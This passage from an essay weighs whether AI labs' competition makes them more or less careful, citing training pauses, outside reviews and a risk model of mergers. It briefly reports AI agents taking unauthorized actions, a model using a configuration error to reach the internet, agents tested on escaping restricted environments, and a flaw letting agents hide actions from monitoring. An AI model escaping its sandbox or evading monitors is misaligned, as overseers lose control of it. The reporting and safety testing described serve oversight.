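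Days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its safety report. It then disclosed a partial pause of its own (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). That pause lasted several weeks and may have begun before OpenAI's announcement, so we can't conclude that Anthropic copied its rival. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the companies as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lose customers.

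In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company stopped training its most capable models on September 20, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on October 1, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

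Neither company seems to have lost its position because of these pauses. By September 11, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, the model whose hacking ability had worried it in August. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand was so high that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. In mid-November, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top two places on the Artificial Analysis index.

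These pauses were short, so they are weak evidence of how much a developer loses by holding back. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, about an eighth of the best open-weight model's lag behind the leading closed models. The two companies also paused at roughly the same time in August, so neither let the other pull ahead. And OpenAI was short of computing power, so pausing training may have hurt it less than usual if it could use the idle chips to serve customers. Nobody has tested whether a leading developer could pause alone for six months.

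Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". The companies chose when to stop, what to stop and when to start again, and outsiders could check only part of this.

### Outside reviewers and pressure from staff

OpenAI did let outsiders examine some of its systems. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, reported in October that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses. One would have let AI agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters reports that the groups hadn't verified the fixes. Anthropic also arranged for METR to review its July incidents.

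These companies can lose staff as well as customers, which may give them a reason to invite people who might embarrass them. A developer in a simple race to the bottom would have little reason to do so. Several people who had led safety or ethics work at OpenAI had recently left by August, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the pause. If unhappy researchers can move to a rival, competition gives a company a reason to be careful. It can also make a company less careful if those who leave are the ones who used to object.

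Rivals can also weaken each other's refusals. In February 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let it use Claude without restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Frontier Voices. Altman said OpenAI shared those limits, then signed his own deal with the Pentagon the same week. The episode shows how quickly a large customer can find another supplier when one developer refuses. It doesn't prove that OpenAI gave up more, because Frontier Voices also reports that OpenAI got terms the Pentagon had refused to offer Anthropic.

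Staff concern hasn't stopped development either. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios in November that recent advances raised doubts about whether future models could be safely released. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Both companies released stronger models that month. These may not have been the models that worried the staff most, but neither company has announced it will stop building the next ones.

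### Whether fewer developers would be safer

People who favor having many AI developers worry most about who controls AI. The technologist Ramez Naam argues in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) that "Concentration of power is the greatest risk" and that spreading AI's abilities widely can make people safer. Cotra warns in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that the leading AI company could gain unprecedented power, particularly if AI begins to improve itself very quickly.

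People who worry more about racing have tested the opposite view by imagining that the US government helped OpenAI take over Anthropic by force. One answer, from someone who trusts OpenAI's leaders less than Anthropic's, is that this would not make human extinction less likely, because Google and others would keep racing and OpenAI's leaders would run the merged company. But the same person could favor Google's parent, Alphabet, taking over both companies. That would remove much more of the competition, and Alphabet has less need to hurry because it has other income. It may also protect its models better from theft.

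The answer therefore depends on which companies survive as well as how many. These two effects can work in opposite directions. Suppose three developers are equally likely to build the first very powerful AI. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if the careful one builds it first and 20 percent if either of the others does. The overall risk is then (10 + 20 + 20)/3, or about 16.7 percent.

If one of the less careful companies absorbs the careful one and applies its own standards throughout, the risk rises to 20 percent. The merger then reduces the overall risk only if having one fewer rival cuts the risk from each remaining company by more than a sixth. If the careful company instead absorbs one of the others, and the two remaining companies are equally likely to win, the risk falls to 15 percent even if neither slows down.

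One objection is that this ignores what could happen after the merger. Two companies could later agree to slow down more easily than three. Each would also have a one-in-two chance of winning instead of one in three, so it would have 1.5 times as much reason to make its own system safe. A reply is that one large company may be harder to regulate or stop than two smaller ones. Removing a competitor can also speed up the remaining companies, since they can take its customers. A merger could also give a struggling company's chips to people who would use them better.

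To reverse the thought experiment, suppose a court splits the careful company horizontally into two halves, each with a one-in-six chance of winning. If both halves stay careful, the risk remains 16.7 percent, not counting any extra racing. If new managers make one half as careless as its rivals, the risk rises to 18.3 percent. Splitting one of the less careful companies could lower the risk if one half became more careful, but a court choosing managers for their business experience would have no particular reason to expect that.

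### How a forced split would differ from the departures

The voluntary departures differ from a forced split in ways that probably matter.

Amodei and his colleagues chose to leave OpenAI partly because of their views on safety, so Anthropic started with unusually concerned staff. A court breaking up a developer would instead assign teams by product or contract. If employees could then move freely, those most concerned about safety might gather in one company and leave the other more reckless. That would be particularly dangerous in Polborn's model, where the most reckless developer sets the risk for everyone.

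Anthropic's founders also didn't take OpenAI's models or chips with them when they left. Anthropic started in 2021 and didn't release its first Claude model to the public until 2023, which gave OpenAI time to adjust. If a company were split in two, both halves could have a frontier model on the first day, so any increase in racing would probably come much sooner than it did after Anthropic's founding.

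We can learn something about motives and policies from the departures. Anthropic's policy change is direct evidence that a frontier developer will weaken a promise because of what rivals might do, and the spread of safety frameworks suggests that rivals will copy precautions that don't put them too far behind. But demand, investment and the models' abilities all grew along with the number of developers, and we have no other history of the industry to compare with this one, so we can't tell how much testing each new rival added or removed.

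OpenAI's challenge to Google is the closest precedent for ending a developer's dominance. Google had no equal in AI research when Altman wrote to Musk in 2015. In Gan's model, the first rival adds the most danger, but only because a lone developer is cautious. Google did not keep its lead long enough to show whether it would have been cautious.
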